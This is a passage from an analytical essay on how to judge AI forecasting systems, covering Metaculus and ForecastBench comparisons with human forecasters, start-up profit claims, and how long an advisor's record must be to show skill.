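The summer 2026 interval is an estimate from the published p-value, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The samples are small. In the Metaculus contests, the two sides shared 113 questions in the third quarter of 2024, 122 in the fourth quarter, and 93 in the second quarter of 2025. The bot "team" in the fourth quarter of 2024 was a single bot.

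Until mid-2025, these contests showed that the professionals were better than the bots, but not whether the bots were catching up. Metaculus noted that the bots' true score might have been about −15 all along, with luck causing the changes from contest to contest. The score also measures only the gap between the two teams, so it might not show progress by the bots if the professionals also improved as they practiced together.

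The bots' improvement in 2026 is too large to attribute to luck. Their score rose by 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, four times the standard error of the change. The later contest had fewer multiple-choice questions, on which the bots had done worst, but applying the 2026 mix of questions to the 2025 results would have raised the earlier score by only 1.3 points.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

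Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' lead of 0.26 points over the bots had a p-value of 0.935. This means that if the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, 93.5% of the time. The p-value is not the probability that the teams are equally good. If the professionals were really three points better, the bots would still do at least as well as they did about one time in five.

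To show that the teams are about equal, an analyst must choose a margin too small to matter and show that the true gap probably lies within it. Suppose the margin is five points, or a difference of about 5% in the probability given to the outcome. The usual test is whether a 90% interval fits inside the margin. The spring interval, from −4.3 to 1.8, fits, but the summer interval, from about −5.5 to 5.0, extends slightly beyond it. The spring results are therefore better evidence that the teams are close, even though the gap was smaller in summer.

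Neither season had enough questions to reliably detect a small difference. If the professionals had a true lead of two points, the spring contest would have had only a 19% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Raising that to 80% would take about 650 questions, or six to seven seasons at 99 questions each, and both the bots and the professionals would change in that time.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) discusses a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Their reason is that chance limits how well anyone can forecast, and good human forecasters are already near that limit. If they are right, the bots' score should level off around zero, the human level. The contests so far are limited evidence for this, because two seasons close to zero also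 fit a steady rise that has only just reached the human level.

Metaculus reports that in spring the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the teams' average scores were nearly even. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, a split as uneven as 64% to 36% would have occurred only about 1% of the time. The average is the more useful measure for someone who mainly wants to avoid being badly wrong, because it gives large misses more weight than a count of wins does.

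The near-parity is also the result of a team of ten selected bots, and someone seeking advice will often consult just one. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, and on the individual leaderboard the professionals took the first four places and six of the top ten. Most of the leading bots are specialized systems that add tools for research and for combining forecasts to a general model. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these specialized systems.

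The contest also did not identify the best bot. In the bots' own tournament, the ten leading bots of spring 2026 had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9 after up to 297 questions each. The intervals around these scores were about 8.5 points wide, and Metaculus could not clearly rank any of the ten above another. The bots' makers could also change the models and prompts during the season, so one bot's score may combine the results of several versions.

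Some bot makers raised their scores without forecasting any better. When a question had a whole-number answer but accepted decimals, their bots put all the probability on whole numbers. People could not easily do the same, because they had to enter forecasts by clicking on a screen. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it discovers them.

### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. In September, an AI won the summer Cup, the first to do so according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Astral Codex Ten reported in July that forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning.

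Fifty questions are too few to identify the best forecaster. The forecaster with five-point errors in Aldous's simulations would beat the one with ten-point errors only about 70% of the time over that many questions.

The leading scores were also close together. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) includes a leaderboard on which the leading bot had 661 points and the leading person 621 on August 20. In Metaculus's spring contest between professionals and bots, luck typically moved the gap between the two teams by about 18 points on a single question. If luck affected these two contestants as much, it would move the gap between their totals by about 130 points over fifty questions, more than three times the bot's 40-point lead.

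Partway through the summer season, four of the spring top ten were in the top ten again, two people and two bots. Another bot, Preseen-Chestnut, had fallen to 40th. If fifty equally skilled contestants had entered both seasons, about two of the top ten would repeat by luck on average, and four or more would repeat about 10% of the time.

The number of bots near the top is better evidence of skill than who won. In late August, bots from several makers held five of the top ten places, which one lucky system cannot explain. But the bots may use similar models and read the same news, so their results may not be independent. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, describes the recent tournaments as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". The autumn Cup will add another season of evidence, but Metaculus lists its closing date as January 1, 2027.

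### ForecastBench and the two-year-old human record

ForecastBench, another live test, releases questions in rounds of 500. Half concern published data series, such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The Forecasting Research Institute claimed in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that AI has likely caught up with superforecasters on this test.

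The institute tested whether each leading system's accuracy differed from that of the superforecasters' median forecast. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for a system from the forecasting company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. As with the Metaculus results, these figures do not establish that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. A p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 standard errors, so the data would be consistent with a true gap nearly three times as large as the observed one. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

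The human scores in the comparison come from 39 superforecasters who answered a single round of questions in July 2024, and by August 2026 only 57 of their market questions had outcomes. The AI systems answered different questions later, so the institute has to adjust the scores for question difficulty. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published later in July, objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in disputing the claim of parity. But the objection is sound, because the Good Judgment Project's experiments found that teamwork improves accuracy. The institute's result is better evidence of how AI compares with individual superforecasters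 than of how it compares with the teams that clients can hire.

The age of the human record could bias the comparison in either direction. On market questions, the institute scores each forecaster relative to the market price. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, today's AI systems are scored against a stronger benchmark than the superforecasters were, and the comparison understates the AI systems' skill. If people have since learned to forecast better with AI tools, the comparison understates how well people can forecast now.

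Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times backtest on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market. It says superforecasters have beaten the market on these decisions, for example in September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, the market put it in the low 90s, and the cut came. One such success is weak evidence of skill, because if the true chance was 92%, someone who rounded it up to 100% would beat the market 92% of the time.

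The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. On November 19, Alexander wrote that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, still citing the July comparison.

### The price they were shown

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so anyone can get a respectable score by copying it. The institute had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the prices it saw. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that GPT-4.5 was the best model in the comparison at the time, though superforecasters were still ahead.

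*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis published in August, compared the market price with 527 entries that each had at least 50 market questions with known outcomes. After a correction that limited the false discovery rate to 5%, 442 entries did worse than the market price and none did better.

Dominus describes this as the price the forecasters saw, but the scoring rule uses the price on the day their forecasts were due, which is ten days newer. The newer price has a better average Brier score, by 0.0076, so the test is somewhat too strict. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than someone who had copied the older price the forecasters were given.

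The institute tested its own simple models on the same questions with and without the market price, and scored them on an index where 100 is perfect and answering 50% every time earns 50. The models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have earned 70.9. A user who saw only the scores with the price might think the models forecast well, although their forecasts were slightly worse than the market's.

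Two entries beat the market before correction for multiple tests. The superforecasters' median was better by 0.0173 on the Brier score (p = 0.017), and Cassi's system was better by 0.0220 (p = 0.004). Dominus argues that neither needs the correction, because other people had named them before the analysis.

That argument works for the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited before anyone knew the outcomes, but it is much weaker for Cassi. The institute named Cassi's system in July because it had ranked highly, and many of the same questions count toward the August result. This resembles finding the coin-flipper with the longest run and then testing that same run for luck. Cassi may well have an edge over the market, but questions that resolve after July would be a fairer test.

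Many of the market questions are also poor tests of skill. About half had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which already implied a nearly certain outcome. Forecasters tend to do best relative to the market when prices are near 50%, and a user could judge skill better from a record on those questions than from a much longer record on near-certainties.

Scores from different dates are also hard to compare. The superforecasters' published index for market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although none of their forecasts had changed. The index depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions, and newer questions had raised that average.

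Rankings are more stable. New entries join the main leaderboard after 50 days, because the institute found that market rankings have largely settled by then. Their correlation levels off at about 0.8 to 0.9, and about 70% of the entries in the top quarter stay there, compared with 25% by chance. Mutual fund rankings are much less stable from year to year. But the field includes weak older models as well as the best current systems, which makes stable rankings easier to achieve. A top-quarter place after 50 days is therefore good evidence that a system is better than most, but it does little to show that the system is better than others near the top.

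### Fifty days of trading

Live trading contests between AI agents typically last 30 to 50 days. The table shows how much luck affects returns over such periods, assuming each agent has a tracking error of 20 percentage points a year, as a portfolio of a few volatile shares might.

| | 30 trading days | 50 trading days |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of luck | 6.9 points | 8.9 points |
| Lead over the benchmark needed for a t-statistic of 2 | 13.8 points | 17.8 points |
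| Information ratio needed | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| Expected gap between first and last among ten agents without skill | 21 points | 27 points |

The figures in the last row are correct only if the agents' luck is independent. Agents that hold the same shares will finish closer together, but even then a gap of ten or twenty points between two models is not unusual. The ratios in the third row are far above 1.0, which is already exceptional.

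A contest this short is also unlikely to identify a skilled agent. If one agent has an information ratio of 1.0 and nine others have no skill, the skilled agent will be in first place after 50 trading days about 19% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Forecasting contests of about the same length are more informative because a bot can answer a hundred separate questions in that time.

### Start-ups that report large profits

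Two founders of AI forecasting start-ups gave Alexander much more impressive figures in 2026. A founder of Preseen, whose bot had come third in the spring Cup, said that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. A founder of FutureSearch claimed that it was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which balances bets on rising shares against bets on falling ones. Alexander acknowledged that this could be luck but believed the founders.

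The Kalshi account multiplied its original $35 stake by about 57,000, which would be hard to achieve by luck. By Markov's inequality, someone making fair bets without skill has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that, however they arrange the bets. But this limit applies to one account chosen in advance, and Alexander heard about this one because it had succeeded. A trader could also afford to lose $35 many times and start again. A hundred attempts would cost $3,500 and raise the limit on the chance of at least one success to about 1 in 570.

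Knowing the number of bets would help to tell skill from luck. Sixteen successful all-or-nothing bets at even odds could have turned $35 into $2 million, as could thousands of small bets with a modest edge. Success over many small bets would be much better evidence of skill. It is plausible because, according to Alexander, such systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week, but an investor would need a dated list of the bets, including those from any accounts that failed.

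Preseen's other results make skill more likely. Its bots placed second and fifth among 173 in Metaculus's spring tournament, and one beat all the human contestants in a finance contest called Market Pulse. These results are public and Preseen did not choose the questions, so they deserve more weight than an account of its profits.

Even if the profit came entirely from skill, nobody should expect it to continue at the same rate, because of the process Berk and Green describe. When Alexander asked whether the AI could do it again, the founder said no, because it had already taken most of the easy money and other people's systems were competing for the rest.

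The stock-market claim is harder to assess. A market-neutral portfolio should earn about the same whether the market rises or falls, so its natural benchmark is cash. Comparing it with the stock market adds the market's ups and downs to the result. If the portfolio has a yearly standard deviation of 10 points and the market 16, the difference between their returns has a standard deviation of about 19. A 25-point lead over the market after one year would then have a t-statistic of 1.3. The same lead over cash would have a t-statistic of 2.5, which would be good evidence if FutureSearch were the only firm trying this, but many firms are, and those that lose money have little reason to publicize their results.

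### Judging research proposals

Some advice can't be checked against a market price or an early outcome. A funder deciding between two research projects may wait years for the chosen one's results and never learn what the rejected one would have produced. One way to test an AI on such decisions is to compare its choices with those of experts.

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of 5.2 percentage points, so the model was 1.9 standard errors above chance, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Selecting the best of several models also raises the expected score. If ten models had guessed at random, the best would be expected to score about 58%.

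The test was too small to show whether the model had a modest ability. A model that truly agreed with experts 60% of the time would have about a 50% chance of passing a significance test on 92 pairs, and would need about 190 pairs for an 80% chance. The sample was large enough, however, to show that the model agreed with the experts less often than people did. Baig and colleagues estimated that people agreed with the experts 77% of the time.

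Newer models did not do measurably better on this task, even as bots were drawing level with professional forecasters. In a November rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Sarah Wang found that two scored near chance and one below it. But the test uses agreement with experts as a substitute for the outcome, so a model would lose points for recognizing good projects the experts had overlooked. Only the results of the research could show that the model was right.

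## Whether skill on short questions carries over to long ones

AI forecasters can build a large record quickly only on questions that resolve soon. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions in about a week, but told them to write only questions that would resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025. ForecastBench accepts questions with longer horizons, but most of its questions that have resolved so far had the shortest horizons, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*.

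Scoring only the long questions that resolve early can favor forecasters whose probabilities are too high. A question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had resolved early in this way. Suppose that 100 events each have a 30% chance of happening within ten years, and six happen in the first two years. On those six, someone who gave every event a 90% chance has a Brier score of 0.01, which is better than the 0.49 of someone who correctly gave 30%.

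### How much a short record can explain

Let r be the correlation between forecasters' ability on short questions and their ability on long ones. Even an unlimited record on short questions, which would measure short-run ability perfectly, would explain only r² of the variance in long-run ability. At r = 0.5, that is 25%.

The table shows how much we could learn about forecasters' skill on long questions from an endless record of short ones, if both skills follow bell curves. The last column gives the number of independent long questions that would tell us as much, if forecasters' errors range from 10 to 20 points, as in the earlier example based on Aldous's simulations.

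| Correlation (r) | Variance explained (r²) | Typical long-run rank of someone in the top 2% on short questions | Chance that the better of two short-run forecasters is also better in the long run | Long questions that would reveal as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 69th percentile | 56% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 89th percentile | 67% | 67 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 97th percentile | 80% | 360 |

An actual record on short questions explains less, because luck also affects the scores. In the same example, skill accounts for a third of the variance in scores after 100 questions and two-thirds after 400. At r = 0.5, the record therefore explains about 8% of the variance in long-run ability after 100 questions and 17% after 400, and adding more short questions cannot raise this above 25%.

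A record on short questions is more useful than these percentages suggest. At r = 0.5, a forecaster from the top 2% on short questions is still a much better choice for long ones than a forecaster picked at random. But the correlation measures forecasters only relative to one another, and even the best of them may be unable to beat a simple benchmark 25 years ahead.

Nobody knows r for AI systems. To measure it, researchers would need many systems with scored answers to both short and long questions, and today's models did not exist five years ago. The nearest evidence comes from people.

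### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Even for people, there are few good studies. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that old forecasts are often too vague to score. A precise forecast can also become impossible to check if the agency that reliably measured the outcome has stopped doing so.

Tetlock's study of expert judgment included a small set of precise questions with horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years. Participants estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that their borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers after the last 25-year period ended in 2022. It counted participants as experts if they specialized in the subject.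 The Brier scores in the table are averages over all three horizons.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 13 in 1988, 34 in 1997 | 34 in 1997 |
| Experts among them | 4 in 1988, 11 in 1997 | 9 |
| Changes within 25 years | 5 of 42 questions | 9 of 40 questions |
| Experts' Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts' Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Worsening per extra year of horizon | 0.002 | 0.005 |

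On nuclear weapons, experts beat both the non-experts and a benchmark that always gave the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts, so their advantage did not come only from predicting it more often. On borders, both groups beat the benchmark, but the difference between them was well within the margin of error.

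*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports that the experts' advantage on nuclear weapons grew with the forecast horizon. At 25 years, given one random country that had gone nuclear and one that had not, specialists' forecasts would have rated the first as more likely to do so 97% of the time, and generalists' forecasts 89% of the time. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* suggests that this may be because nuclear proliferation is a fairly technical subject.

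These results are good evidence that some people can forecast slow changes decades ahead, but weaker evidence about who can. The five nuclear changes came from only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, because the researchers asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years. Pakistan tested its weapons in response to India's tests in 1998, so there may have been only two separate surprises. The comparison of experts with non-experts had a p-value below 0.001, but it treated 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as independent. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and most participants spent only about an hour on the nuclear questions.

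Forecasts of nuclear war show how much a long record can depend on one event. In 1997, the proliferation experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. None was used, so the experts had the better Brier score on the 10- and 25-year questions, 0.01 against 0.06. If one had been used before 2007, the experts would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73.

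### Short-run accuracy and views of the distant future

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity, such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Some questions resolved within three years, and others ran to 2100. The institute hoped to use accuracy on the short-run questions to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust more.

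The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172. The correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest, so the early results could not settle the disagreement about these risks.

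This does not mean that r is zero, because the institute compared early accuracy with people's opinions about 2100, which nobody can score yet. The comparison could also have missed a real correlation between accuracy and opinion. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If skill accounted for a third of the variance in early scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as only about 0.12.

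The early questions also did little to separate the participants. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and individuals beat neither a simple rule that predicted no change nor one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat the trend rule.

Superforecasters and specialists both made large errors in opposite directions, underestimating progress in AI and overestimating it in climate technology, though their overall accuracy did not show this. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the progress that AI made on four tests, and specialists gave it 24.6%. For carbon capture from the air in 2024, the specialists' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Specialists expected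 faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which helped their scores on AI and hurt them on climate. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

### When nearly everyone is wrong about AI

A good record in one subject may not carry over to another, even over a short horizon. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

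Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. By September it had scored 94%. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026.

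Superforecasters' skill in geopolitics did not protect them from these errors. But the many misses are weaker evidence than they seem, because they share a cause. Todd explains that AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Anyone who expected progress to slow would have been wrong about test scores, revenue and mathematics together. If ten such forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.7, they provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

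Forecasters who expected still faster progress were also wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that the measurable parts were happening at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. They came closer than most, but if progress had really slowed in 2025, they would have looked reckless compared with the superforecasters.

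People who were right about AI's abilities may also predict its effects poorly. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, AI agents and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024, but most of his predictions about politics and culture failed. Nardo argues that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine what happens with AI, so the record on technical questions will matter less.

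### Substitutes for late outcomes

People who cannot wait for an outcome can instead check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent. If an AI gives a recession a 40% chance within five years and a 35% chance within ten, at least one answer is wrong, because the ten years include the first five. A tester can ask an AI thousands of such questions in a day. Daniel Paleka and colleagues published a set of consistency checks for language models in 2025.

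Tetlock and colleagues tried a looser check on their human forecasters. If an event has a chance f of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

If the risk stays constant, a 10% chance in five years becomes 19% in ten and 41% in 25. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their estimates by less than this formula implies. The proliferation experts, who were more accurate, came closest to it, though their difference from the others was not statistically significant. The formula is not a strict rule of logic, since a risk can rise or fall over time.

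Checking whether a forecaster's short-term and long-term estimates are consistent can reveal careless or confused reasoning, but passing the check is weak evidence of accuracy. Someone who puts the risk of a war at 1% a year should give it a 22% chance within 25 years, and someone who puts it at 3% should say 53%. Both forecasters would be consistent, and the check can't show which is closer to the truth. Forecasters who reason consistently from the same wrong estimate will all pass.

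Another substitute is to score today's forecasts against the later forecasts of people with good records. A forecast about 2040 could be scored in 2027 against the forecast of a panel that has seen another year of news. This rewards people who anticipate how informed opinion will change, and it removes much of the luck, because the panel gives a probability, whereas the event would give only 0 or 1.

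Scoring people by their squared distance from a panel's forecast penalizes anyone who is right when the panel is wrong. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did win one. Under this method, someone who said 3% would have had a nearly perfect score, and someone who said 30% would have had a penalty of 0.077. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would have been 0.94 and 0.49 based on the actual outcome. A later panel would have known more, but the ranking would still be reversed wherever its members shared the mistake. Contestants would also learn to predict the panel's opinion, even when they thought it was wrong.

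Agreement between forecasters has the same weakness. Astral Codex Ten reports that FutureSearch's AI put the chance of halving the rate of respiratory infections in the United States by 2040 at 7%, Preseen's put it at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5% to 10%. The agreement is some evidence against gross errors, but the two systems' errors may not be independent, and nobody can check the forecasts until 2040.

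Early indicators are the third substitute, and the only one that brings in new facts about the world. Bosse and colleagues drew on 2,500 texts for their questions, 500 of which explained forecasts of companies' revenue in 2030 or 2035. The resulting questions resolved within three months, so they could show whether an AI understood a company's current situation but not whether the long-term forecasts were right.

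An early indicator is more informative the more closely it tracks the final outcome. Suppose that 80% of research projects that eventually succeed pass a two-year milestone, and 50% of those that eventually fail also pass it. Passing then raises a 50% chance of success only to 62%. These percentages have to come from earlier projects, and they may not apply to a new kind of project. If everyone relies on the same outdated link between milestone and outcome, the early results will mislead them all. Test scores could have misled people about AI's own effects. They rose far faster than most people predicted, but Todd notes that, as most forecasters had expected, large effects on employment and economic output had not appeared by October 2026.

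### Whether an AI's reasoning carries over

Skill on short questions may carry over to long ones because both use many of the same abilities, such as finding comparable cases and weighing evidence. In Bosse and colleagues' study, more capable models did better on questions ranging from court cases to hurricanes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.134, compared with 0.179 for the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) tested how well models predict the results of studies that follow people over time. General ability explained 60% of the variation between models, a correlation of about 0.77. But the best model in that comparison, which was already old, was right only 65% of the time, and the trend implied a ceiling of 77%.

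However, *the promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that distant forecasts are closer to opinion polls than to predictions, because they depend on so many uncertain steps. Suppose a plan succeeds only if ten independent steps all succeed, and each has a 95% chance. A forecaster who gives each step a 90% chance is only five points off on each, but gives the whole plan about a 35% chance instead of about 60%.

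Small errors in estimating growth also compound. A forecast of 3% annual growth when the true rate is 2% will be about 1% too high after one year and 28% too high after 25. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (2025) proves a related result for models trained to predict how a system changes. Under its assumptions, a model that predicts well over long horizons also does well over short ones, but the reverse need not hold.

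For some AI forecasts, models that do better at short range even tend to do worse at longer range. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, had 28 models forecast events in a computer game in which rival civilizations grow, fight and sometimes collapse. Each model gave a range of possible values, and the researchers scored the whole range. More capable models tended to be more accurate at the shortest horizon (rank correlation 0.67) but less accurate at the longest (−0.42).

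Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal in 1,339 records of measles seasons in American states from 1928 to 1962. The correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 at twenty weeks. More capable models detected the rapid growth of an outbreak and extended it further, so their highest estimates were far too high when the outbreak ended. On artificial data with steady growth followed by a similar crash, the more capable models still forecast better.

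A contest with yes-or-no questions might not reveal this failure at all. On the game's yes-or-no questions, more capable models did better even at long range, because a Brier score can't exceed 1 however far a model overshoots. The size of the overshoot might matter a great deal to an investor or a health agency.

When the researchers told the models that a series showed COVID-19 cases in a particular country, the more capable models again forecast better than the less capable ones. The same kind of hint made no difference for hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize Brazil's prices, but it still followed the trend and gave a central estimate about seven million times too high.

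These failures don't establish that better models give worse long-range advice in general. The longest measles forecasts covered only twenty weeks, and the reversal appeared in series with rapid growth that could suddenly end. In AI research, where rapid growth continued, extending the trend would have been more accurate than the superforecasters' predictions. A short record therefore can't show whether a model can predict when a trend will break, unless the record includes some breaks.

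Two other tests suggest that users should compare models at the horizon they care about. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a model trained for the task scored higher than the general model GLM-5.3 on short horizons (56.4 versus 48.9) but lower on long ones (52.3 versus 57.4). *Edustories* (2026) asked models and experts to judge how real classroom cases had turned out. The best model was right 58% of the time, about as often as the weaker experts, and it had particular trouble telling short-term success from long-term success.

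Advice also usually compares choices. A company may ask what will happen if it builds a factory and if it doesn't, but it will see only one of the two results. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the result differs. They can see the outcomes of both choices quickly, but only in a world much simpler than the company's.

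## How long an AI advisor's record must be

Because skill on short questions may not carry over to long ones, the best evidence about an advisor is a record of decisions like the ones people will ask it to make. An AI can make thousands of these at once, but a single recession or election can determine the results of many of them. The number of separate periods in the record therefore matters more than the number of decisions.

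### Counting independent outcomes

Suppose an AI makes N decisions in the same period and every pair of results has a correlation of ρ. The effective number of outcomes is then

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

At a correlation of ρ = 0.05 between decisions, 100 decisions provide as much information as 17 independent ones, and 1,000 provide as much as 19.6. The effective number of independent decisions cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here, no matter how many decisions the AI makes or how many copies of it run at once.

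Medical researchers use the same formula, because patients in one trial or one doctor's practice tend to have similar results. *The Effective Sample Size and an Alternative Small-Sample Degrees-of-Freedom Method* (Faes, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2009) applies it to two trials of ovarian cancer treatments with 793 patients in total. A correlation of only 0.038 between survival times within a trial reduced the effective number of patients to 49. At that correlation, a single trial could not count as more than about 26 patients, whatever its size.

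Adding new periods to an AI advisor's record helps more than adding forecasts within the same periods, just as adding groups to a study helps more than enlarging the existing ones. Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, describe a study in which four doctors each recruited 32 patients. A correlation of 0.017 among patients of the same doctor cut the effective sample size from 128 to 84 and the study's power from 80% to 61%. To restore the power, the four doctors would have needed almost 80 patients each, or about 320 in total. With sixteen doctors, 160 patients would have been enough.

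Testing a rival model on the same questions doesn't lengthen the first model's record either, because it adds no new outcomes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of them now old. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula three models count as about 1.2. That correlation overstates how similar the models' mistakes were, because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for every model, so even models with unrelated mistakes would have correlated errors.

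An advisor might beat the benchmark by an average of 0.2 standard deviations per decision, which for even-money bets means winning 60% of them. It would then need about 196 independent outcomes (7.85 / 0.2²) to have an 80% chance of passing the usual significance test. If outcomes in the same period have a correlation of 0.05 with each other, each period supplies the equivalent of at most 20 independent outcomes, so the record has to cover about ten periods. That takes ten weeks if outcomes arrive within a week, ten years if they take a year, and a century if they take ten years.

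The table shows how many periods other advisors need, rounded up and assuming unlimited decisions in each period. The edges and correlations are assumptions, so these record lengths are illustrations, not published findings.

| Edge per decision (standard deviations) | Independent outcomes needed | Periods at ρ = 0.01 | Periods at ρ = 0.05 | Periods at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,140 | 32 | 157 | 628 |
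| 0.1 | 785 | 8 | 40 | 157 |
| 0.2 | 196 | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 49 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

The smallest numbers are too low in practice, because nobody knows ρ in advance. A tester has to estimate it from how much the results vary between periods, which is impossible with one period and unreliable with two or three. Even with ten periods, having to estimate ρ lowers the power from 80% to about 70%, and the tester needs about twelve periods to get back to 80%.

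### Three advisors

An AI that answers 1,000 questions a week, all of which resolve by the end of the week, can complete ten periods in ten weeks. But a war or a banking crisis can affect the answers for months. Suppose the results of consecutive weeks have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further week apart. The AI then needs about 28 weeks to collect as much evidence as ten independent weeks. Faes and colleagues show that correlation between periods, unlike correlation within a period, sets no upper limit on the evidence, because weeks that are far apart are almost independent.

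The assumed edge of 0.2 may also be too high. In MacKay's example, someone who knows the true odds has an edge of only 0.1 over a forecaster who is ten points off, and detecting that edge would take 40 independent weeks. Detecting an edge of 0.05 over a market price would take three years.

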